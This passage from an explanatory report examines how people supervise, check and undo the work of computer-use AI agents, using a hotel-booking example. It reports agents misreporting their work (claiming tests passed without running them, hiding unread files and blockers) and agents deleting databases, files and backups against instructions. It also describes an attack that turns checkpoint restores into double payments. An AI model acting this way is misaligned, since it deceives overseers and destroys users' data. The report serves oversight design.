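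Placing the agent's text beside the live page made this worse. Eight participants described switching between the two, and often missed actions as a result. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, for example assuming it had picked the cheapest product. Tang and colleagues suggest marking the page itself to show what the agent read and which options it considered. For the hotel, a label beside the chosen room could read "Nearest of six rooms under $150", so the traveller wouldn't have to look away from the page to find the reason.

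### Preventing a bad action or stopping it

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent in a study with 48 participants on live websites. The strategies, some of which were based on a plan, differed in how they divided the work between user and agent and how closely they involved the user.

Agents took problematic actions less often with the plan-based strategies, but users did not become correspondingly better at intervening once such an action was visible. The choice of strategy more reliably affected how many problematic actions users encountered than whether they could correct them.

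Suppose an agent makes 20 bad choices in 100 bookings and the traveller stops 30% of them, so 14 go through. If a plan halves the number of bad choices to 10 and the traveller still stops 30%, 7 go through. The plan has prevented harm, but the traveller is no better at catching the remaining bad choices. A designer who counted only the harm might conclude that the live controls were working well.

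This result is more encouraging for planning than that of He and colleagues, who found that editing made plans slightly worse. He and colleagues scored the written plans, whereas Chen and colleagues counted problematic actions on real sites. A plan could reduce problematic actions by keeping the agent to agreed steps, even if the user is poor at finding mistakes in the plan.

No strategy was best on every subjective measure, and trust differed most clearly between contexts. According to their comments, participants decided whether to intervene partly based on whether a risky moment seemed to need their judgement.

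### Why a stop button is not enough

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four conditions for a person to prevent harm reliably. There must be an action that would prevent the harm, and the person must be able to carry it out. They must also know that the risk is imminent and which action would avert it, and they must want to avert it.

A stop button lets users interrupt the agent, but it doesn't show them when they need to. Suppose the agent reaches a payment page on which the hotel has already ticked a box for $38 of travel insurance. The traveller is watching with a hand on the mouse and does not want insurance, but the page looks like every other payment page, so they see no reason to press "Stop". A larger button would not help, but a note beside the total might alert them that it includes $38 of insurance they did not request.

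People can find evidence of a fault and still miss what it means. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants worked with an agent on a program whose refund rules contained a fault. In 71 attempts over two rounds, they produced evidence that exposed the fault 35 times, recognized what it meant 30 times, and fixed the fault 26 times. Most of the failures happened because participants never found the evidence, but in five attempts they found it and didn't recognize what it meant.

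Timing is another difficulty. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) examines how people oversee agents in a computational biology laboratory. According to the Social Science Research Council's summary, users need enough knowledge, visibility and control to act before small errors grow into serious ones. For the traveller, a warning about insurance is useful on the payment page but much less useful in the confirmation email.

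### What developers do in practice

Studies that ask people to watch an agent cannot show whether they would do so at work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used programming agents regularly, most of them daily. The developers oversaw agents in four ways: setting limits and writing standing instructions in advance, planning the work with the agent, monitoring it while it ran, and reviewing the results. They talked most about the final review and rarely monitored an agent live.

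The researchers suspect this was because the developers had divided their work into small pieces that an agent could finish quickly and the developer could test separately. Watching every step would have taken more time than it saved. Most of the developers never deliberately read the agent's reasoning as it worked, and those who did mostly skimmed it. One developer said the agent's explanation of its actions was wrong about 10% of the time but always sounded confident.

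Instead, they relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run or a conversation with too many turns. One had found that after 30 minutes to an hour, the agent began doing things nobody had asked for. A long run is a useful warning that an agent is stuck, but an agent can also make a mistake, such as booking the wrong nights, without taking longer than usual.

Some developers who found a mistake during a run preferred to start again. One said that after a correction the agent "doesn't get back on track", so they stopped it, rewrote the request and restarted. CowPilot's users had more success with brief takeovers, perhaps because they only needed to get past one confusing page, whereas a developer's agent may have built a lot of later work on the mistake. For the hotel booking, restarting during the search loses little work, but restarting after payment is risky because the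 new run could make a second booking.

Twelve of the 17 developers, like the researchers, worked for Microsoft, and the interviews took place in July and August 2025. The developers were also experienced users who could test the agent's work. The study is good evidence that even people with the skill to monitor an agent may decide that monitoring isn't worth the time, but it doesn't show that travellers would be as good at choosing when to check on the agent.

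### When the user has left the screen

The less a user watches an agent, the more time it saves them. If the traveller could book a room by hand in five minutes, they lose a minute by watching an agent take six, but save four and a half minutes if they do other work and spend only 30 seconds answering its questions.

Occasional glances are a poor compromise. Suppose the payment page is visible for five seconds before the agent acts, and the traveller looks at the screen for five seconds once a minute. The traveller has about a one in six chance of seeing the page at all, and even then may not have time to react. The agent therefore needs to wait for the traveller's approval before important steps. CowPilot goes ahead if the user doesn't object within five seconds, which is suitable for clicking a search filter but not for making a payment.

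Some products can work while nobody is watching. ChatGPT Work's cloud browser can continue after the user closes the app or turns off the computer. Codex can operate a locked Mac, as MacRumors reported in *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* (2026). OpenAI says Codex covers every display while it has the Mac temporarily unlocked. If someone touches the keyboard or mouse, Codex locks the Mac again and cannot unlock it automatically until the user has unlocked it manually. This protects the desktop from passers-by, but a returning user cannot simply look at the screen to see how the work is going.

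Such users depend on notifications, which can fail too. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), an analysis of posts by users of the OpenClaw agent, notes that requests for supervision can repeat a question the user has already answered or arrive where the user cannot answer. The traveller, on a train with only a phone, can't act on "Action needed on your computer." "The Harbour now costs $170 a night, above your $150 limit. Book it, or keep looking?" gives them enough information to decide. If they don't reply, the agent can keep searching, but it should not book the more expensive room.

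Frequent questions are much harder to manage when several agents run at once. If each of ten agents needs help once every 20 minutes, the user gets a request every two minutes on average, and each one may concern a different task. Adomaitis, writing for the research institute RISE, suggests borrowing from real-time strategy games, in which a player directs many units without controlling each one constantly. The display shows where the player's attention is needed, and the player can zoom in, give new orders and zoom out. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) similarly recommends grouping an agent's actions by goal, with updates at points where the user could intervene. A traveller arranging a trip might see "Hotel: waiting for your choice" and "Train: comparing times" instead of a list of 80 clicks.

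An alarm could also determine which agents the user looks at. *CURA* (2026) describes a system that estimates during a run whether an agent is likely to fail and calls a supervising model if the risk is high enough. The supervisor can send the agent a short correction or make it start again with a new plan. In a test with 361 tasks, the alarm called the supervisor for 69, and 46 of those still failed. Only two of the other 292 failed.

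Someone who checked only the flagged runs would therefore have reviewed 19% of the tasks and found 46 of the 48 failures, so the flags are a very good way to direct a person's attention. But two thirds of the flagged tasks failed even with a strong model supervising them, so knowing where the trouble was usually wasn't enough to fix it. A person might do better than the model supervisor, particularly if the agent lacked information only the user had, but Chen and colleagues' results suggest that this would not happen automatically.

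### Conversation at the user's pace

A conversational assistant needs much less support for watching and taking over. If a traveller asks about hotels and leaves for an hour, the reply will still be there when they return. They can read it twice, check a price or ask what "near the station" means before the conversation continues.

A conversational assistant is also simpler to stop than an agent, because interrupting a reply only leaves the traveller with part of an answer. Interrupting an agent may leave a half-completed form or a room on hold.

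## Checking finished work

The traveller returns to a message from the agent: "All done! The Harbour is booked." But the agent may have booked the wrong nights, booked the right ones but left a box ticked that signs the traveller up for marketing emails, or made no booking. The traveller therefore has to check that the result is right, that nothing else changed and that the report is true. With a conversational assistant, the user usually has to judge only the answer.

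### Where to look

*VeriCUA* (2026), which describes an automated checker, distinguishes three kinds of evidence of an agent's work: the record of what the agent saw and did, the current screen, and the saved state, such as files, databases and settings. These can conflict, as when the record includes a click on "Confirm" but the booking site rejected the payment a moment later.

*Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) describes software that marks a click as successful once the computer has delivered it, whether or not the click had the intended effect. The paper also notes that the screen shows an application's rendering of a document, which can differ from the document itself. A spreadsheet cell can display $420 while the file contains $419.60, so the agent checks the saved file. For a hotel booking, the closest equivalent is to reopen the list of bookings in the traveller's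 account.

Products can present the evidence in several ways, and each is better for some checks than for others.

| Display | What it helps the user check | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Full action trace | Each action and the agent's reason for it | A small error gets lost in a long list |
| Summary | The result and the main steps | The agent may leave out a problem |
| Flowchart | Whether a step is missing | A badly done step looks the same as a well done one |
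| Screenshots | What a page showed at one moment | The page may not have loaded, or the important line may be further down |
| Citations | Whether a page supports a statement | The link may open a different view of the page |
| Requirements and assumptions | Whether the result fits the request, and what the agent decided itself | A requirement may have a tick it doesn't deserve |
| Before-and-after comparison of files | What the agent added, changed or deleted | It misses changes on websites |

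*HANSEL* (2026), which describes a tool for checking web agents' finished work, notes that a link cited by an agent can lose the filters and sorting the agent used. If the agent sorted hotels by price, the traveller may open the link and find them in another order, with no easy way to confirm which was cheapest.

### What people missed

Three studies at Microsoft Research tested how well people check an agent's work. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents. In the first, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had participants use Magentic-UI to run the pizza, tuna recipe and aquarium tasks described earlier, all at once. Its trace showed the plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

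Participants and the agent together got the pizza order wrong in one of nine completed attempts, the recipes in five of ten and the aquarium prices in ten of twelve. In the failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The participant believed a log entry that the agent had added three items, but checking the basket would have shown that it contained only two.

The aquarium errors were harder to see. In six participants' attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three of the six noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Only two people noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Magentic-UI had asked one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

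Some participants had doubts but didn't act on them. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, said this rather defeated the point, and decided to trust it anyway. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of the errors a better display would have prevented.

### Three shorter displays

The second study tested three ways of condensing the trace. The flowchart showed the agent's steps as connected boxes. The citation display was a short explanation of the answer, with underlined phrases that opened marked-up screenshots. The specification was a list of the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, followed by the assumptions the agent had made.

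The 12 participants, eight of whom had also been in the first study, judged two wrong answers and one right one with each display. They could also reply that they had too little information, which the researchers accepted as correct for some tasks.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
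| Citations | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Judgements of both kinds of answer were most accurate with the specification, but took about a third longer. Each display had its own tasks, so the specification's may have been easier. The numbers are also small, since 39% and 65% represent nine and 15 correct judgements out of 23.

Participants often had trouble connecting the specification to what the agent had done, and they went back to the full trace more often when using the specification than when using the other displays. On average they liked the full trace least overall, but the eight who also ranked the displays for checking work put it first.

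### Faster, but no better at catching errors

For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a symbol opened the relevant part of the trace. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers in each set were wrong.

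| | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval for *g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Hedges' *g* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual results are spread. People who caught an error did so about 41 seconds faster with the new interface, and the standard deviation was about 62 seconds. Dividing these gives 0.67, and a correction for small samples, which tend to exaggerate effects, reduces this to 0.65. The minus sign means people took less time with the new interface. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

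The *g* for speed is large, but its interval includes zero, so the new interface may not have helped people find errors faster. Across all answers, including those that people misjudged, the average saving was only 12 seconds (*g* = −0.29).

The accuracy figures come from 35 correct judgements out of 48 with the ordinary trace and 37 with the new interface. The published averages also imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each one. The whole improvement therefore came from two right answers that people rejected with the ordinary trace. The new interface did not help people find more errors in this sample.

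A study of twelve people can reveal a problem and show how it arises, but it can't measure the problem precisely. Even if all 96 judgements were independent, the true change in accuracy could lie anywhere from about 13 percentage points worse to 21 points better. The interval for the change in confidence only just excludes zero, and the researchers calculated nine effects. Even with no real differences, nine independent comparisons would have a 37% chance of producing at least one interval that excluded zero.

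The rise in misplaced confidence is still plausible, because it fits the much larger experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which explanations made people more willing to accept wrong answers. The ticks may have contributed, because the researchers wrote the requirements by hand and relied on the agent's account of whether it had met them. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the participant saw a green tick.

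Participants could also use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces. Few people would do this for an everyday task, since checking an answer took nearly four minutes on average.

### Why a sensible process is persuasive

Participants who accepted a wrong answer in the second study often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct." But an agent can choose sensible steps and carry them out badly. For the aquarium, it should find the ticket prices, work out the cost of four visits and compare it with the annual passes. Those steps look just as reasonable when the agent has made up the child's price.

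A sensible process is good evidence that an answer is right only if wrong answers usually lack one. Suppose, hypothetically, that 70% of an agent's answers are right, and the process looks sensible for 95% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. Seeing a sensible process then raises the chance that an answer is right from 70% to 71%. Today's agents are good enough at planning that the real gap between right and wrong answers in how often the process looks sensible could well be small.

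Looking at the process does help when a step is missing. One participant caught an error because the agent had skipped a required check of whether a reviewer had a child. A flowchart works well for finding an omission like this, but it cannot show that the agent misread a review.

People also tended to check what was easiest to check, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. The arithmetic is probably the part an agent is least likely to get wrong. Directing people to any fact the agent failed to find would be more useful. One participant ranked the specification first because the other two displays had made the agent look confident when it had little basis for its answer.

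### Why standards shift

In the first study, people added dishes after seeing the restaurant's menu, and others changed the format of a list after seeing it. Three people noticed that the aquarium's prices varied by day. One wanted the calculation to use the average price, another the highest price, and the third only weekend prices. They could not have specified this at the start because they didn't yet know that the prices varied.

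A result can meet the requirements written before the agent started, even if the user no longer wants that result. Some participants in the third study wanted to edit the requirements and assumptions and have the agent revise its work to match.

Users can also overlook a failure when their standard for success shifts. One person asked an agent for all the tuna appetizer recipes, noticed that it had found five of the six, and considered that good enough. That may have been sensible, but a user who didn't know about the sixth recipe would have accepted an incomplete result without deciding to. Showing the original request beside the result would help users distinguish a change of mind from a shortfall they overlooked.

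### Whether the agent's report is true

Many users will read only the agent's final message. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these messages with the software's logs in a public collection of 5,851 real programming sessions. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical message contained four claims. On average, the message mentioned 9.4% of the actions. A model given only the message could reconstruct about a fifth of the log.

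Nobody would want a message that listed all 59 actions, but unsupported claims are a more serious problem than omissions. One agent reported that all tests had passed, although it had searched the test files without running them. Another reported that it had submitted a code change for review when it had only inspected existing work.

When an agent departed from its plan, its final message also tended to resemble the plan more than the work (correlation 0.55). This measure compares broad types of action, such as reading and writing, so it doesn't show that the messages were wrong about the outcome. But it suggests that the final message is an unreliable way to learn that the agent departed from its plan. For example, if a traveller's agent planned to compare five hotels but compared only two, its message could easily read as if it had compared all five.

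Having another model check the claims against the log may not be enough. Of 99 claims that simple matching rules could not settle, a model found support in the log for 66 and a human reader for 36.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on reviews of documents and code. The files were short enough for the model to take in all at once. The agents still left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs, even though a file counted as read if the agent saw a single distinctive line of it.

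The report was misleading in 80.4% of these incomplete reviews. The agent falsely claimed a complete review in 52.8% of them and didn't mention the gap in another 27.5%. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file. A user who relied on such a claim would therefore have misjudged both how much the agent had read and how good the review was.

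Severe cases are much rarer in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe overselling of success in 1.8% of sessions from the same public collection and 0.1% of sessions at Transluce, the research organization that ran the study. In one public session, the agent deleted a failing test and then said it had converted the tests.

Zhang counted a case as severe only if it was flagrant or had serious consequences. Smyth and colleagues counted any unread file that the agent failed to disclose, and their tasks were long enough to make skipping files likely. The lower figure, 1.8%, is therefore a better guide to how often a false report does real damage. At that rate, someone who runs five sessions a day would encounter a severe case about once every 11 days.

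Newer models do not necessarily report the problems they run into more reliably. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reported that the two models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The accompanying safety report, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), covers this behaviour in a section called "Blocker Deception".

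OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduced these omissions. This suggests that the models can often recognize an obstacle and report it if told to, so part of the problem is easy to fix. But a developer building a booking agent on the same models would need to add similar instructions and test them. If the old hotel confirmation is missing and the agent guesses the dates, the traveller won't realize they are a guess without knowing that the file was missing.

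Honesty about obstacles can worsen while other kinds of honesty improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* had earlier reported that misleading claims about the model's own capabilities fell to 4.2% in an internal test, from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, is less reassured by the stable scores on the other tests. Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow, and therefore regards a lack of improvement as falling behind.

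### Changes that nobody mentioned

A before-and-after comparison can reveal a change that the agent left out of its report. The software records the contents of certain folders before the agent starts and after it finishes, then lists every file that was added, changed or deleted. If the traveller asked the agent to rename their hotel confirmations, the list might show 12 renamed files and one deleted file. Programmers review code similarly, by looking at the lines that changed.

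The comparison covers only the places the software recorded, so it would miss an email the agent sent or a marketing subscription on the booking site. It also doesn't show which private files the agent opened, because reading a file does not change its contents. The user needs the action trace for that. If the user was working in the same folder, the list will mix their changes with the agent's.

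Some unwanted changes on a website are also easy to test for. VeriCUA's checker can write a small test for one requirement that checks the relevant data against a condition. For the hotel, the condition could be that the account contains exactly one booking from 5 to 8 March. This would catch a missing booking, or a duplicate that the traveller might overlook after seeing one correct confirmation.

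None of the three Microsoft studies tested a before-and-after comparison, so they don't show how well people would use one. Such a comparison is likely to work best when the agent should have changed very little. A list of 13 files is easy to read, but a list of 2,000 would be as tiring to read as a full trace.

### A useful completion report

A completion report is the message an agent gives the user when it stops work. It should state what the agent did, assumed, skipped and left unfinished, and any side effects. In the hotel booking example, the traveller had approved a non-refundable room and asked the agent to save the confirmation in the Travel folder.

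| Part | What the traveller reads | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Done | "The Harbour, one adult, Friday 5 March to Monday 8 March. $420 paid. The booking appears in your account." | The booking site, reopened after payment |
| Different from the request | "**No free cancellation.** You approved this before payment." | The booking compared with the agreed plan |
| Assumed | "You are travelling alone, as in the old booking." | The agent's own account |
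| Skipped | "Two hotels whose pages did not load. **One of them may be nearer.**" | The log compared with the search results |
| Left undone | "The confirmation is not in your Travel folder, because the agent has no access to it." | The folder compared with the request |
| Also changed | "The booking site now has your card saved." | The account settings before and after |

Software can check most of these lines against something other than the agent's account. The list of assumptions is the exception, because the agent may make an assumption without realizing it. An assumption is worth listing if a different choice would have changed the booking. If the agent lists 30, the traveller will probably miss the important one.

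Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend linking each claim about an outcome to the action that verified it, and marking claims that have no such action. An agent that books travel should therefore report "The booking appears in your account" only if it reopened the account and found the booking. Otherwise, it should report "Payment sent, booking not confirmed", so that the traveller knows to check before leaving for the airport.

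The wording also needs to distinguish missing information from bad news, as the yellow and red symbols did in the third study. A traveller who reads "Cancellation terms not found" knows to look them up, while one who reads "No refund" knows that cancelling will cost $420. If cancellation is free, the report should give the deadline, because a traveller who spots the wrong dates may have only a few hours to act.

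## Undoing mistakes

Once the free cancellation deadline for a hotel booking has passed, the hotel may keep some or all of the $420 the traveller paid. The harm from a mistake therefore depends partly on what the user can still do after noticing it.

### Three classes of action

An action is reversible if the user can restore the earlier state with almost no effort or expense, as when someone moves a file to the wrong folder and then moves it back. An action is compensable if another action can make up for it with some loss, as when a traveller cancels a booking and pays a fee. An action is irreversible if nothing can restore the earlier state. For example, sending a message is irreversible once someone has read it, because deleting the message does not make them forget it.

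Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) describes an AI agent's irreversible actions. Chris Boyd, a software engineer, gave the OpenClaw agent access to iMessage, and it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed other contacts. Boyd could cut off the agent's access, but the contacts had already received the spam.

The same click can belong to different classes in different apps.

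| Click | Reversible if | Compensable if | Irreversible if |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Delete" | The app moves the file to a bin | The user has last week's copy and can redo the edits | The app erases the only copy |
| "Send" | The mail program is still holding the message | The message is a wrong invoice, and the customer accepts a corrected one | The message reveals a secret, and someone has read it |
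| "Book" | The site holds the room without payment | The hotel charges one night to cancel | The rate has no refund, and the hotel makes no exception |

An action's class can also change over time, such as when a recycle bin is emptied or a deadline passes, and sometimes it is unknown. *SecondChance* (2026), a test of how agents recover from errors, sorts errors into those the researchers have repaired, those that are impossible to repair under stated assumptions, and those whose status is unknown. A booking agent needs an "unknown" category too. If the cancellation terms haven't loaded, it should treat the room as non-refundable until it finds them.

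### Judging the result instead of the action

GoEX, a prototype from the University of California, Berkeley, was an early attempt to build an agent's software around undo. In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that people often find it much easier to judge what an action did than to judge the code before it runs. They concede that checking the process may be better for some work, such as an audit report.

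Letting the agent act first is sensible only if the user can reverse the result or the possible damage is small. GoEx offers two kinds of undo:

- **Reversal:** A language model writes the action together with a second action that should cancel it. GoEx can try the pair on a small imitation of the database, or on a copy of the files, before the user decides. It also records which undo actions worked. Developers can restrict the agent to pairs they have already tested.
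- **Versioning:** The database holds a change as provisional until the user either commits it or rolls it back. For files, GoEx uses Git, a program that records earlier states of a folder. Versioning is more dependable than a reversal written by a model, but it takes more computing resources, and other people may have to wait while a database change is provisional.

For actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email, GoEx limits the agent's access, an approach Patil and colleagues call damage confinement. The prototype searches the user's request for service names to decide which login details to release. This is crude, since a request to "tell Sam on Slack that I'm at the bank" could release the user's bank login details too.

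Patil and colleagues propose a design but don't test whether people judge finished work well. People missed many wrong answers in the Microsoft studies, and undo can't help with a mistake nobody notices. Patil and colleagues also accept that the model may get each new undo action wrong once, but even one error is unacceptable if it erases the only copy of a file.

Where undo does work, it lowers *L*, the cost of a wrong action in Horvitz's rule, so the agent can reasonably ask fewer questions.

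### Holding an action back

An action is easiest to undo before it takes effect. An agent can save an email as a draft for the user to read, edit and send later. It can also stage changes by putting its proposed actions in a queue, where the user or a program checks them before the software carries out those that pass. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites earlier work in which holding external actions in such a queue reduced irreversible mistakes. Patil and colleagues propose that online services offer a "dry run", which would preview the result of an action without making the change.

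A staged action can go out of date while it waits, for example if the room sells out. Some later steps also need a real result, since the agent can't put a booking number in the traveller's calendar before the booking exists. A long queue can also cause approval fatigue.

With delayed sending, the mail program waits perhaps 30 seconds after the user presses "Send", and the user can cancel the message during that time. This works well for someone who notices a missing attachment just after clicking. It does very little for someone who has left an agent working over lunch, because the delay would have to last until they returned.

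### Restoring an earlier state

Version history is the simplest way to recover a file. The storage service keeps an older copy each time the file changes, and the user can restore a version from before the mistake. The service covers only the files it stores and may keep old versions for only a limited time. Similarly, Git does not track anything outside the folder where the user set it up.

A checkpoint records the state of many files at once, and sometimes the state of the agent too. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, write a checkpoint as *d*ₜ = (*c*ₜ, *s*ₜ), where *c*ₜ is the agent's context, meaning the text it is working from, and *s*ₜ is the state of its workspace. Their software, also called AgentRewind, saves one each time the model makes a decision. A rewind then has four steps:

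1. The agent judges that it is stuck and picks an earlier checkpoint from a list of summaries.
2. It writes a note about what it has learned, such as which approach failed.
3. The software stops the run and restores the workspace by reversing later edits, bringing back deleted files and removing new ones.
4. The software restores the earlier context and adds the note, and the agent continues from there.

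Zhuang and colleagues tested AgentRewind on 82 long engineering tasks. Agents that could only continue from their current state completed 62.2% of the tasks with GPT-5.4 and 33.7% with GPT-5.4 mini. AgentRewind had a higher success rate with both models, and it also did better than restarting from scratch with notes from earlier attempts. With GPT-5.4, having another model reject unsafe actions in advance led to markedly worse results than continuing from the current state, although the test measured completed work and not harm.

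After each failed attempt, the agents in this test received a message describing the first requirement they had not met. A booking agent would lack this help. If its user wanted to leave on Sunday and it booked another day, the booking site would not flag the mistake.

A rewind needs to restore both the context and the workspace. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that deleting messages from the agent's conversation does not reverse a change to a file or recall a request the agent has sent. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) warns against keeping too much of the conversation, because facts the agent learned before a restore may no longer be true. For example, the agent might keep a note that the hotel confirmation is in the Travel folder after the restore has removed the confirmation.

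### When other people or programs have reacted

AgentRewind cannot undo anything outside the workspace, such as a payment. *ACRFence* (2026) describes how a dishonest recipient could exploit this limit:

1. A user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob, and the agent makes the transfer with a unique reference number.
2. The agent contacts a receipt service that Bob controls, which sends back a faulty response and crashes the agent.
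3. The software restores a checkpoint from before the transfer.
4. The agent sends the money again with a new reference number, so the bank accepts it as a new payment.

A hotel site that crashed just after taking payment could cause a double booking in much the same way, even if no one was dishonest. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that after a restore, an agent may write a slightly different request, which the server treats as new. One safeguard is to store the original reference number outside the checkpoint and reuse it, so the bank or hotel can recognize the repeated request. The agent should also check for an existing booking before it pays.

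Restoring a checkpoint can also destroy good work. *ACRFence* lists a problem in the programming tool Cursor, where undoing one agent's changes also reverted the work of unrelated agents. People's work can be lost in the same way. Suppose an agent mislabels a column in a shared budget on Monday, and a colleague has added 40 rows by Wednesday. Restoring the version from before the mistake would fix the label but delete the 40 rows. Reversing only the agent's edit would be better, but it would not correct a report that the colleague had already written using the wrong label.

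### Compensating actions

When the agent changes something outside the user's computer, the software can record an action that would make up for it, such as "cancel booking 8841". If something goes wrong, the software carries out the recorded actions, normally starting with the most recent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes Planarian, a system that does this for remote changes and uses saved copies for local ones.

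The method works only if the compensating actions exist and succeed. The hotel's cancellation page might be down, or the deadline might have passed. Some effects remain even after compensation succeeds. If the agent gave a friend the wrong arrival day, the traveller can send a correction, but the friend may already have taken that day off work.

The software also needs a record of what the agent did. The taxonomy by Cheng and colleagues covers whether a product keeps such a record and lets the user review it. Without that record, a user might cancel the hotel and never learn that the agent had also booked a parking space.

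### Working on a copy

An agent can also work on a copy of the user's files. The user then reviews the differences, and the software merges the accepted changes into the original. Merging becomes difficult if someone has edited the original in the meantime, because the software then has to combine two sets of changes. The method is also little help with live websites, since a user cannot make a private copy of a hotel's bookings, for example.

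The copy has to be fully separate from the original. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. According to *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026), the developer had told the agent, "Only modify the copy, don't touch the original." A Windows directory junction, a folder that links to another folder, made the original files look like part of the copy. The local Git history disappeared along with the files.

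Nobody has independently verified the developer's account. If it is right, the instruction was clear and rewording it would probably not have helped, but removing the agent's permission to change the original files would have.

### Three incidents

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who had told it not to change anything. According to Lemkin's posts from the time, quoted by LatestLY, the agent claimed that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database, but Lemkin then found that "the rollback did work".

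Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered database changes, as The Stack pointed out, though using it also discarded everything done since the checkpoint. Replit attributed the agent's claim to hallucination, according to SFist (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, said the company had introduced automatic separation of development and live databases, a better rollback system and a mode in which the agent only plans. Separate databases would have helped most, because the agent would have deleted only test data.

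Personal computers hold files that are just as hard to replace. In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber the pages in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. Claude deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes on constitutional law. It admitted the deletion and said the files could not be restored, according to a Polish translation of its message in PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły* (2026).

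Baude got everything back from Dropbox, which had kept earlier versions where Claude could not reach them. Cross notes that neither the model nor the way Claude accessed the files is public, so it isn't clear whether the cause was a misread instruction, a software fault or overly broad permissions. Version history helped whatever the cause. Giving Claude a copy of the old notes to work on, and no access to the syllabus, would probably have prevented the loss.

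Three months earlier, a developer had asked Claude Opus 5 to back up a Windows computer. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*, which is based on the developer's Reddit post, the agent thought it had put the backup in the wrong place and tried to delete that copy. It misinterpreted the format of the folder's path, deleted the user's entire profile folder instead, and wrote "Sorry, typo."

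The agent used a command that erases files without moving them to the bin. If the agent had been limited to moving files to the bin, the developer could have dragged the folder back out. A recent backup would also have helped, but the developer didn't have one and had asked the agent to make it.

### Backups the agent can delete

A backup is much less useful if the agent can delete it too. In April 2026, an agent in Cursor deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company, with a single request to the company's cloud provider, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* describes a similar case in which the agent deleted two and a half years of a website's records and their backups.

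The PocketOS agent afterwards wrote a long confession, which eDiscovery Today's *Claude AI Agent Deletes* (2026) quotes. The agent wrote that it had guessed instead of checking and had not read the provider's documentation. The confession may help explain the failure, but the company needed a backup kept under a login the agent did not have.

Replit's agent and Claude both told users that their data was gone when it was still recoverable. Two cases that became news partly because they were dramatic can't show how often agents make this mistake. But a user who believes such a message may give up or start rebuilding the files from memory. Vanlightly, an engineer who writes about recovering from agents' errors, considers Lemkin lucky to have tried the rollback against the Replit agent's advice.

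The product should therefore get its recovery information from the storage system. A message such as "Dropbox has a version of this file from 11:42" would have been far more useful to Baude than Claude's opinion.

### Letting the agent repair its own mistake

The developer's profile folder disappeared because the agent was trying to correct what it thought was its own mistake. A repair can do more damage than the original error.

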